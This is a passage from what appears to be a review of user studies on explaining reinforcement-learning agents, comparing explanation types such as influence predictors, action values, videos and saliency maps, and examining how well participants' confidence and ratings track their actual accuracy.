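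The 81 participants had to predict whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants weren't told which. To ensure that everyone started with a wrong idea of what the agent would do, the program waited for each participant's first guess and then made the shapes on that route dangerous, so the agent went the other way. The participant then saw either an explanation or only the correct answer, and made two more predictions with the same shapes dangerous.

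| Explanation | Participants | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 21 | 86% |
| Average action value on each path | 21 | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 19 | 63% |
| None | 20 | 55% |

Only the difference between influence predictors and no explanation was statistically significant. Influence predictors led average action values by four people, 18 out of 21 compared with 14. The study would have needed about 75 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

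Participants who saw average action values read, for example, that the average was 9.84 if the agent went up and 9.66 if it went down. These numbers show which path the agent prefers in that round, but they leave out the shapes, which people need to know about to predict the next round. Unsurprisingly, a sentence naming the dangerous shape worked better. In their written reasons, 71% of the people who saw such sentences used the kinds of information the sentences contained, compared with 28% of those who saw average action values. People who saw average action values relied heavily on what the agent had done before, much like people who had no explanation.

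The sentences don't specify when anything would happen, so they are not outcome sequences. They also may not be entirely faithful to the agent. Like the components of the Hybrid Reward Architecture, each influence predictor assumes that all later actions will serve its own source of reward, even if that source is a danger the agent would avoid. The predictors also largely measure how close a danger is, because their discount factor of 0.5 gives a danger five steps away only 3% of its full weight. Together, the predictors favoured the agent's actual action 72% of the time, and more often in states where at least one influence was strong. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also applied the method to Crafter, a more complicated game, but report no results from participants for that game.

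None of these studies compares an outcome sequence with the single action value it adds up to. Towers and colleagues tested expected rewards by time step but had no group that saw action values. Amitai and colleagues compared outcomes with values split by source, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues used averages along a path, which are not the values the agent compares when it chooses an action. No experiment described here confirms that a sequence would help, though the drone example makes it seem obvious.

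### Do people know when they have understood?

In the Ms Pacman survey, participants rated their confidence in each answer. The table groups the answers by confidence and shows how many were correct:

| Stated confidence | Videos | Other three explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfident or very unconfident | 14 of 37 (38%) | 65 of 236 (28%) |
| Neutral | 45 of 92 (49%) | 109 of 376 (29%) |
| Confident or very confident | 154 of 271 (57%) | 172 of 588 (29%) |

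Confident answers were more likely to be right with the videos, but with the other explanations confidence made practically no difference to accuracy, and people were still confident about roughly half of their answers. For a developer, such explanations may be worse than none, since someone who is confident about the wrong goal has less reason to keep looking. Across participants, average confidence was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.16).

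Participants then rated each type of explanation from 1 to 5:

| | Confidence | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next action | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Reward summaries | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |

Participants rated the reward summaries lowest on all three questions, even though their accuracy with the summaries was second-highest. They felt they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, but were right only about half as often with the sentences. Ratings alone would not have shown that participants did no better than guessing with the saliency maps, which they rated above the summaries.

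The thesis and the paper report the same accuracies and ratings, but the abstract of the thesis gives a more favourable impression. It states that people preferred the new explanations of the future in both of the thesis's surveys, but in this survey they preferred only the videos, not the summaries. Both texts also say that "neutral" was the most common confidence level for the summaries, with 136 answers, while their tables show 132 neutral answers and 149 confident ones.

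Other studies found similar gaps between what people liked and what helped them. In Amitai and colleagues' second study, 57% of participants ranked the outcome videos first, although accuracy was lowest with them. Accuracy was highest with the combination, but 53% ranked it last, and one participant called it too confusing. In the first study, accuracy was lowest with the plain summary videos, which had the highest average satisfaction rating (5.4 out of 7), though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In Septon and colleagues' studies, reward bars improved accuracy but did not make people more confident or satisfied than the HIGHLIGHTS videos did.

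*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested images that show how a game screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. The images helped people recognise agents' strategies, but participants were dissatisfied with them, and some complained of visual flaws. Recognising the strategies better also didn't help participants choose a suitable agent for a given task. Better results on one objective test of understanding may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

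Ratings can still be useful because people may stop using the most accurate explanation if they find it exhausting, and a test in which they are paid to read it won't reveal this. Amitai and colleagues suggest letting users open the parts of a combined explanation one at a time. Gyevnar and Towers likewise want objective measures to complement ratings instead of replacing them.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues' participants were better judges of what helped them. Of those who described their explanation as useful, 89% got both predictions right. Participants in this study saw the correct answer after every prediction, while those in the Ms Pacman survey never found out whether they were right. Feedback may have helped people notice when an explanation was helping them, but the studies differ in many other ways, so testing this would require an experiment with and without feedback.
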